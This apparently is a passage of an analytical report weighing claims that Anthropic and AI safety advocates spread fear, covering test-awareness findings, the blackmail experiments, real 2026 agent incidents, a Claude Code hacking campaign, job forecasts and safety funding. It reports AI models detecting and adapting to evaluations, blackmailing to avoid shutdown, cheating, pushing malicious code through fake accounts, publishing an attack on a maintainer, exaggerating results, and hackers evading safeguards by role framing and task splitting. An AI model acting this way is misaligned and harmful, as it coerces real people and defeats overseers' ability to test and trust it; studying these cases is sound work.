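In the same essay, Amodei accused others of something like fear-mongering. He wrote that during 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He rejected the view that an AI takeover is inevitable, or even probable "from first principles". He also wrote that much stronger rules would need stronger evidence of imminent danger than anyone had. Someone trying to frighten the public as much as possible would have left this out. Still, he also asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses in a data centre who might take over the world, and most will remember that better than the caveats.

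Several outsiders also believed in October that Clark meant what he said. Neil Chilson is the most persuasive, because he opposes most AI regulation and it would have suited him to call Anthropic's staff liars.

The warnings do, however, have commercial value. A company that describes its product as almost too powerful to release is also advertising it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made this point about a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public while promoting its skill in computer security. Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated tools or said how often it raised false alarms. Khlaaf thought that withholding it served the company's "safety first" image while preventing independent experts from checking the claims. Ajder, another specialist quoted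 in the same article as Khlaaf, found the claims substantial and did not regard them as "security theatre". Khlaaf's complaint is a good one whatever Anthropic's motives, because outsiders cannot check the claims without the evidence.

Keith Rabois objected that a company that believed these warnings would stop building AI. But Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act carefully, and that others would build the technology without him, so continuing is at least consistent with his beliefs. The objection would be hard to answer if he thought disaster was likely whatever anyone did. His beliefs may be false, and they are convenient for someone who runs an AI company. Even if continuing is unwise, it is weak evidence of lying, since people often act against warnings they believe, as most smokers do.

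The evidence as a whole makes it unlikely that the warnings are a pretence, but sincerity can itself make people less accurate. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme against people with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers lived with their chimps, badly wanted the project to succeed, and unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. When one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded and counted every sign his own chimp made, the evidence that it had learned language did not hold up. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, think that most AI safety researchers are genuinely concerned, and that this is one reason they may read too much into what their models do.

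### Situational awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Clark's essay relied on a claim that signs of situational awareness had "jumped" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports the measurements behind this claim. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had another AI system play users or set up fictional workplaces, and try to provoke bad behaviour. In about 13 per cent of the transcripts, Claude refused or pointed out that something was odd. In one, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and then dropping it as soon as Claude engaged with it. Claude told the user, "I think you're testing me," and said that people don't change their minds like that.

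AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, examined early versions of the model. In AISI's scenarios, it volunteered 16.6 per cent of the time that it was in a test, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo found unambiguous references to testing in 58 per cent of cases, against 22 per cent for Opus 4.1.

The signs had jumped, as Clark wrote. But when AISI directly asked the model to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as its predecessors. The increase was in how often the model brought the subject up, and Anthropic suspected this was because it had expanded the part of the model's training that covered situations like these. Anthropic also noted that most of the scenarios that drew such comments would have made a human reader suspicious too.

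Clark went well beyond this when he wrote that bigger systems seem to show awareness "that they are things". A system that notices a user behaving implausibly is making a judgement about the user, not about itself. Summerfield and colleagues had objected to a similar leap in an earlier paper on test recognition. In their view, a program can tell pictures of indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Clark did say that his fears did not depend on real self-awareness, but that makes his image of a hammer announcing "I am a hammer" misleading.

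The finding was also inconvenient for Anthropic because it cast doubt on the model's good safety results. Apollo had seen no strategic deception in its tasks, compared with rates of up to 12 per cent for other models, but it could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic maintained that its evidence of the model's safety was sound, since pilot users had seen nothing surprising and the model made no comments about being tested in many less obvious scenarios. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, mostly agreed, because the model had also improved in situations where it had no sign that it was being tested.

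By 2026 the worry about testing looked better founded, even though the remarks that had struck Clark had become rarer. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites AISI's finding that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. The model mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent, so a tester who only counted the remarks would have concluded that the problem was going away.

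Anthropic checks its models' internal activity as well as their writing for signs that they recognise a test, as it had already done with Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November 2026, reported the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Cheema complained that Anthropic had said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is the figure a regulator would most want.

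OpenAI has found the same thing in its own models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Clark was therefore right that something real had changed and that it would make AI systems harder to assess, but his claim that the pile of clothes was "coming to life" is no better supported than it was in 2025.

### The blackmail experiments

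Sacks's favourite example of fear-mongering is a set of experiments on what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI system working on its own takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic first described a version of the experiments in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and published a larger study of models from several developers in June.

The researchers gave each model control of an email account at a fictional company, with access to sensitive data and nobody checking its messages. In the best-known scenario, according to The Decoder, the model learned from the emails that a manager was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 drafted a message threatening to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown, though nobody had told it to blackmail anyone. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash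 resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

Sacks attacked the study on Fox Business in April 2026. He said the researchers had "to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get their headline, in a situation where blackmail was "really the only logical result". He argued that the model was following instructions, not scheming. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports that he also called the study "irresponsible" and said that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

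Much of this has credible support. Summerfield and colleagues had criticized the setup nine months earlier. They noted that, according to the study's supplementary material, the researchers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal, put it under strong pressure, and shaped the story in other ways that encouraged blackmail. The result therefore proves that models can resort to blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often they would do so in an ordinary office. Summerfield and colleagues also wanted researchers to test whether the behavior seemed threatening mainly because of the story around it. For example, a model that wavers between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend alarms nobody, though it may formally be doing the same thing as one that wavers about whether to let someone shut it down.

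A 96 per cent blackmail rate in a scenario found by searching shows that the model has a weakness. It does not measure the chance of blackmail in ordinary use, which also depends on how often similar situations arise. The weakness is more worrying because the same scenario worked on models from five companies.

Sacks's other explanation, that the models were only following instructions, is less convincing. Blackmail was the "only logical result" only for a system that had to reach its goal by any means. An employee in the same position could complain, or do nothing and lose the job. Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, although researchers disagree about how far such text reflects what a model is computing. The models also don't seem to have been just playing along with a story. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in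 about 55 per cent of the runs in which it had stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of the runs in which it had called the situation a test.

Amodei answered the complaint about the setup in his January essay, writing that critics who talk of "entrapment" miss the point because ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards. In one experiment that used Anthropic's real training environments, a model cheated after being told not to, and then became destructive in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. This is a good reason to run artificial experiments, but it doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs. Amodei also admitted that Anthropic had deliberately "broadcasted" the blackmail result more loudly than others. The percentages spread much more widely than the caveats, as Anthropic must have expected.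 This is Sacks's best case for the charge that the company spread alarm beyond the evidence. Summerfield and colleagues made a similar criticism, but they asked for better experiments because they took the risk seriously.

By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a perfect score on the test and never chose blackmail. Anthropic thought the tendency to blackmail came from the text on which models first learn, and that its later safety training, which was mostly chat, had failed to remove it in models that use tools. Showing a model examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

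Anthropic announced that it had fixed its most frightening result, which a company that depended on fear would be unlikely to do. But the perfect score is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic withheld the full results of these tests from its report on Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them so often. "We do not trust it to be representative," it wrote in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic also conceded in May that Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios much like the test, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more than later models did.

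*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers for new failures. In the simulations, models secretly altered research code, helped a user hide fraud, and mislabelled records. Lynch and colleagues took more care than Anthropic had in 2025 to say that they were looking for failures and that their percentages were rough.

They also pointed to a real incident, in which a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used piece of charting software, rejected a change submitted by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was an AI system trying to coerce a real person outside any laboratory, which is close to what Sacks said nobody had seen. It differs from the blackmail scenario because nobody was shutting the agent down and it published its attack without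 first making a threat.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, during UK AISI's tests of hacking skills. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The people it targeted had nothing to do with the test, and none were harmed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI counted 19 such actions from a few connected behaviours, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This was not ordinary use either, because AISI had switched off some safeguards, given the models internet access, and not told them to stay off it.

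Unlike in the blackmail study, nobody had written a story to make the model target these people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would hurt real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. This weakens the argument that bad behaviour in a test is harmless because the model thinks the situation is staged, since a model can mistakenly think the same when real people are involved.

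Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### The Chinese hacking campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed the hackers in mid-September and believed with high confidence that they were working for the Chinese state.

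The hackers got round Claude's safeguards by telling it it worked for a legitimate security firm and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and collected passwords and data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The company called this the first reported case of a large cyberattack done mostly without human effort.

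Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation immediately became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun thought Anthropic was using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. Meta had released many open models, so LeCun also had an interest in whether they were regulated.

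The report makes a rather poor argument for restricting open models, because the hackers used a closed one. Anthropic could reply that it caught them only because it could watch how they used Claude, which nobody can do once hackers run a model on their own computers. That is a fair point about open models, but it also shows how easily a company can turn an embarrassing misuse of its product into a reason to prefer that product. Anthropic also concluded that defenders needed tools like Claude.

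LeCun held no government post, but he made the same accusation Sacks had made a month earlier. The hacking report does not seem to have become a large part of Sacks's own case. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) records the blackmail study and Amodei's forecast about jobs as the examples Sacks gave when he discussed Anthropic's supposed fear campaigns on *All-In* in August 2026.

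Security researchers had more specific doubts than LeCun. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as internet addresses and samples of malicious code, that normally let other defenders check a report and search their own systems. The hackers had mostly used common, freely available tools and had succeeded against few of their targets. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, couldn't believe that attackers were getting work out of these models that nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected its statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands in total, often several per second.

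These were good reasons to doubt how new and effective the campaign was, but much weaker reasons to think Anthropic had made it up. The report included details that someone inventing a frightening story would have left out. For example, Claude had often exaggerated its results and claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully automated attacks. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is the weakest part of the report, because only Anthropic could calculate it and it depends on how the work is counted. If a hacker spends ten minutes choosing a target and the software then scans it for nine hours, the hacker accounts for about 2 per cent of the time but arguably contributed more to the crime than the software did.

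The incidents of 2026 made the main claim easier to believe, because they made it much harder to argue that models were incapable of such work. In addition to AISI's findings, Axios reported that OpenAI models broke into a real website during an evaluation by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The testers had given the models internet access by mistake, and the site had the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. Those tests ran with reduced safeguards, and they don't establish who was behind the 2025 campaign or how much Claude did in it.

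### Amodei's forecast of job losses

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and that unemployment might rise to between 10 and 20 per cent. This prediction differs from the other cases because no experiment can test it. In August 2026 Sacks described the forecast as part of a campaign planned for maximum attention, and noted that former President Barack Obama had helped to spread the forecast.

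Sacks was right that the claim remained unsubstantiated. The early end of Amodei's range passed in May 2026 without an obvious loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, but the range runs to May 2030, so the forecast hasn't failed. Sacks spoke fifteen months after the forecast. Shortform's summary of the podcast wrongly dates the forecast to 2023, which would mean that more than half of the period had already passed.

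It is difficult to hold Amodei to the forecast because he said that AI "could" do this. If most of the jobs survive until 2030, he can say he was describing a possibility. A fairer test would have required a probability, a definition of an entry-level white-collar job, and a way to separate AI's effect from that of an ordinary recession. Without these, a precise-sounding fraction gave the public an impression of knowledge that nobody had. This complaint about accuracy is reasonable and would stand even if the prediction came true.

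It is less clear what Anthropic gained from the forecast. Employers might take the claim that AI can do half of their junior staff's work as a sales pitch, but the forecast annoyed the administration and gave voters a reason to dislike the whole industry. The investor Gavin Baker made roughly this complaint in August 2026, when he blamed Amodei for the public's hostility to AI and for some of the opposition to new data centres, and asked him to present the technology more positively.

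Amodei replied that he did not think the hostility was "primarily caused by me or any other AI leader warning about AI's risks", and called it a crisis of trust, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). He thought AI companies would regain trust by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer, not through a "glitzy marketing campaign". He said the most accurate criticism of these companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered such benefits. He may be right that trust was already low, but hearing that half the jobs in their line of work may soon disappear is reason enough for people to be hostile.

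## The accusation of a funded "doomer" lobby

Unlike Anthropic, most of the nonprofits and campaigners who warn about AI have no product to sell, so accusing them of regulatory capture makes little sense. In autumn 2025, White House adviser Krishnan instead described them as a political faction that had lost power, and fellow adviser Sacks claimed that a few billionaires had paid to turn Americans against AI.

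### Krishnan's criticism

On X, in the same October week as the exchange between Sacks and Clark, Krishnan called the safety advocates natural allies of the left who were now out of power. He said their intellectual range was limited and accused them of trying to make national law through California. He also urged them to talk to "people in the real world using, selling, adopting AI", Zeff reported.

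Some people on the other side thought he was partly right. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht called the post a "measured articulation of grievances" and conceded that the safety movement had made "genuine mistakes, overreaches and hasty political alignments". He wanted the advocates to make a deal with the technology investors in Trump's coalition, so he had reason to be conciliatory. Mowshowitz had less reason, but he wrote that month that asking for very long or premature pauses in AI development, which looked crazy to outsiders, was "a key factor in the creation of negative polarization". He meant that people came to oppose the cause because they disliked its supporters.

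The alliance with the left was less natural than Krishnan suggested. Leicht thought the safety advocates were perhaps the least left-wing and most pro-technology opponents Sacks and his allies had. A Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, had also vetoed SB 1047, the strict California bill that many of the advocates had supported.

The complaint about range is harder to judge. The advocates disagree widely about policy. Some want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while the sponsors of SB 53 settled for disclosure. But they often talk mostly to one another. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a Berkeley event where Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told video makers that ordinary people don't use terms like "recursive self-improvement" and warned,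 "No one will understand you." Ladish had learned to explain himself by talking to strangers in bars and airports, much as Krishnan had recommended.

Krishnan was right about California's influence. The leading developers are based there and are unlikely to write separate safety protocols for California, so a state law like SB 53 works to some extent as a national one. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a state should act when Congress hasn't, which was also the disagreement over the moratorium.

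### How Weiss-Blatt reached a billion dollars

In November, Sacks went further, writing on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind the public's distrust of AI and that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He singled out Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

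Sacks based his claims about the funding on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. She had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, the risk that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. She traced much of their funding to a few donors in or close to effective altruism: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who later went to prison for fraud.

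She started with two summaries of public data that put the movement's spending on AI risk at $500 million and $883 million. In an X post saved on the bookmarks page *Test Information Space*, she pointed out that both left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, which came from a gift of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu that the institute had converted into dollars. Adding it raised the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Her estimate had reached $1.6 billion by the end of 2024, in Techdirt's *2024*, partly because she had raised her figure for Open Philanthropy's grants from $735 million to about $780 million. The institute's gift and those grants make up about $1.45 billion of that total, leaving about $150 million from all other donors.

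These are cumulative totals. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, so most of the $1.6 billion covers about nine years, an average of nearly $180 million a year. Bankman-Fried's giving ended when FTX collapsed in 2022.

The total is a seriously flawed measure of propaganda. The $665 million is what one institute received, not what it spent. In 2025 the institute set up a programme to fund online videos and other media about AI safety, with a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year.

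Weiss-Blatt reached the total of $780 million in grants by adding three of Open Philanthropy's categories, including one for "Global Catastrophic Risks", treating them as different names for the same thing. Much of Open Philanthropy's AI money paid for technical research, some of it at AI companies. Research can produce alarming headlines, as the blackmail experiments did, but a grant to study how a model works is not a publicity campaign. The clearest examples of publicity in Weiss-Blatt's article are grants of $7.5 million and $4.3 million to two popular makers of animated YouTube videos, Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations. The two grants make up about 1.5 per cent of the $780 million. Other grants surely paid for advocacy too, so the true share must be higher, but nobody has shown that advocacy received most of the money.

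Weiss-Blatt has a stronger case when she says the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots. When one foundation provides most of a field's money, groups may hesitate to contradict it, and ideas it dislikes may never get funding. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks portrayed. Both descriptions could be accurate, since hundreds of groups can depend on the same few donors and still argue constantly with one another.

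She also claims, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, that safety organisations test how messages about human extinction work on people of different parties, ages and education levels. Companies and political campaigns routinely do the same. Such testing shows that the groups wanted to persuade people, but not that they disbelieved their own messages.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI had "enormous potential" and posed "some unprecedented risks", and said that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. It did not dispute the billion-dollar figure in the statement Roytburg quoted. Adelstein made the more important point that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

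### Whether the money turned Americans against AI

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He cited the same research at Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

The numbers come from a 2024 Ipsos survey republished in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The statement doesn't mention extinction or any other specific danger, so an American could disagree with it because of bad customer-service chatbots, without having heard of effective altruism.

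Ipsos had asked the same question in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when 78 per cent of Chinese respondents and 35 per cent of Americans agreed. The gap was 43 points then and 44 points two years later. The best-known public warnings about extinction and a good deal of the donors' spending came between the two surveys, and Americans became slightly more favourable to AI over that period. In the 2025 survey, more than 85 per cent agreed in China and just under 45 per cent in the United States, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. American opinion might have improved faster without the warnings, but Sacks's own poll does not show Americans turning against AI.

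Another set of polls fits Sacks's argument better. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Fewer than 40 per cent said they were in 2021 and 2022. This rose to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed at about half since. Weiss-Blatt called 2023 "The Year of AI Panic" because hundreds of researchers and executives signed open letters that year about the danger of extinction. But it was also the first full year in which people could use ChatGPT, read about students cheating with it and wonder about their jobs. The timing alone can't show which of these raised concern. Concern then stopped rising while the donors kept giving, which counts against Sacks's argument.

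Countries also differ in too many ways for a gap between two of them to show what caused it. If American donors had created the gap between the United States and China, countries where they spent little should look more like China. Yet the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that North American and European countries generally cluster together, with less excitement and more nervousness about AI than elsewhere. In Canada, 68 per cent of people expected AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, compared with 67 per cent in the United States. This is an imperfect test, because American films, news and warnings reach Canadians too. But India had the sharpest rise in nervousness of any country between 2024 and 2025, at 14 points, and Moskovitz's funding is unlikely to explain that.

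Trust in government may explain part of the difference, because people who doubt that anyone will control a technology have good reason to expect more harm from it. In the survey, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country, compared with 76 per cent in Indonesia and 81 per cent in Singapore.

Polls may overstate Chinese optimism about AI. Asterisk argues that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A clerk who rushes to learn AI because she fears losing her job may sound enthusiastic to a pollster. The Chinese government also promotes AI and controls the press. In poorer countries, online surveys can reach too many young, urban and educated people. Stanford HAI warns of this in a different poll, although the differences between countries in that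 poll remained after researchers adjusted for age and education.

Americans mostly don't worry about the AI risks that the donors' campaign emphasised, which suggests that the campaign hasn't shaped their opinion. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 64 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5 per cent expected more. The survey took place nine months before Amodei's forecast about office jobs, so he can't have caused that expectation. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of different messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk came last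 in every demographic group.

Opponents of the safety movement agree that its main message, about extinction, failed. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, which criticises organisations that search for whatever will turn people against AI, concludes that the argument about extinction "largely failed". Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, excerpted in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, also reports that these narratives "failed to resonate with the public". This is awkward for Sacks, who relied on her research for the size of the campaign.

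Still, the warnings do affect people who hear them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. A well-funded campaign could therefore change public opinion if enough people saw its messages.

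Until recently few people did. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that for about a decade the donors mainly tried to persuade elite institutions, and that the people they supported found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. This is a much more plausible account of what the money bought. The money may well have influenced Biden's officials, which is closer to Krishnan's complaint than to Sacks's.

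Paid campaigns aimed at the public came later. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but one video that it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million. The Berkeley event ended an eight-week fellowship whose members had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. Drew Spartz, who spoke there, had made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a reference to a detail deep in the paper. It then got 10 million views. The new title is a better example of fear-mongering than anything in Clark's essay, because it drew attention to the most extreme result of an already contrived experiment.

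Sacks's charge had become more plausible by 2026, but he made it in November 2025 about opinions that pollsters had recorded in 2024. Industry figures had also begun to link the campaigners to violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Extreme warnings may influence an unstable person, and the people who issue them should take that seriously, but one attack doesn't show why millions of other Americans distrust AI.

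### Safety money and industry money

The donors are giving much more than they did when Weiss-Blatt made her estimate. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists roughly $550 million of donations to AI safety in 2025, including about $400 million from Coefficient Giving. It forecasts that Coefficient will give $1 billion in 2026. These figures are rough and count some money twice, but Sacks was right that the cause is well funded. The digest also forecasts $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so some of the safety money now comes from the industry itself.

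The industry's lobbying can look tiny by comparison. In the first half of 2025, two trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, each reported spending nearly $200,000 to lobby California's legislature, and two others reported about $100,000 combined. Mowshowitz, who opposed some of their positions, was struck by how small these sums were.

But comparing $400 million with $500,000 would be misleading, because the first includes laboratory research, salaries and training, while the second covers only registered lobbying by four groups in one state over six months. A fair comparison would need to include safety groups' spending on lobbying alone, which neither Weiss-Blatt's total nor the digest separates out. It would also need to include the industry's political money, such as the more than $100 million that investors and executives were putting into a new campaign committee, according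 to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed larger totals, saying that a network of donors around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Coefficient also funds many causes besides AI. According to the New York Post's summary, the network had given $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, about a tenth of the claimed spending. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's article deceptive, partly because it quoted the head of Build American AI without explaining that the industry's own campaign committee funded his group. A marketing agency working for Build American AI was offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat.

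Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI and civil rights, thought the money on both sides had polarised the field and drawn attention away from harms people already suffer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who campaigns on AI risk, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many were too cozy with those companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt the companies. If he is right, the movement's ties to the industry may have weakened its demands, whereas Sacks thought its money had made them too influential.

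### Critics on the right

The idea that rich Democrats and effective altruists created the opposition to AI also leaves out many of its loudest members. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed a declaration on AI policy along with Senator Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed it too. The declaration, promoted by the Future of Life Institute, called for "Keeping Humans In Charge" and for holding AI companies accountable. The institute is one of the groups Sacks had in mind, so its money may have helped bring the signatories together. But Bannon had his own reasons for fighting Sacks, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

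Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal that included proposals on the safety of frontier models. Leicht thought Hawley was preparing to become even more openly anti-AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia and for years one of Trump's most devoted supporters, complained that the president was helping the AI industry and cryptocurrency donors at the expense of his base and of manufacturers.

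Republican voters were also uneasy. Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, cited a finding that 82 per cent of them wanted limits on what AI is allowed to do. Kleinman works for the Future of Life Institute, and almost anyone might agree to "limits", so the finding is weak evidence of support for a particular law. But Stanford HAI report that in all 50 states, more people feared regulation would do too little than too much. Nationally the figures were 41 and 27 per cent, with more than a third unsure.

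Leicht used this opposition to explain why Sacks attacked effective altruists so often, even though the populists were more hostile to technology. There were "no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators", he wrote, so Sacks could attack the safety movement without starting a fight inside his own party. If he had dismissed worries about jobs or children's mental health in the same way, powerful Republicans would have turned on him. This explanation accounts for a choice of target that puzzled many people at the time, but Leicht had no direct evidence of Sacks's thinking, and Sacks may simply have considered the safety movement better organised and more dangerous.

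### OpenAI's subpoenas

While Sacks and Krishnan were criticising the advocates, some of them were also dealing with subpoenas from OpenAI, which was involved in a private lawsuit. Nothing in the reporting links the subpoenas to the White House.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, described his subpoena from OpenAI on 10 October, four days before Sacks's first post about Anthropic. A sheriff's deputy had served it in August, as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, and Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill to speak out because he didn't want the fight with OpenAI to distract from it.

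In its explanation, OpenAI cited Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it.

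It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about Musk, since Encode had taken a side in his case. But some of the demands on the list, which Kwon published and Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, went much further. OpenAI asked for the identity of every person or organisation that had given Encode money, with dates and amounts. It also asked for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI, whether or not they concerned Musk. Kwon answered that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. That is true of much litigation, but a nonprofit with three full-time employees has to pay for a lawyer before it can negotiate.

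Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI had suggested that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements.

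The other recipients included the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had taken no part in Musk's lawsuit but had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. He said he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him. Instead, he said, it demanded what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

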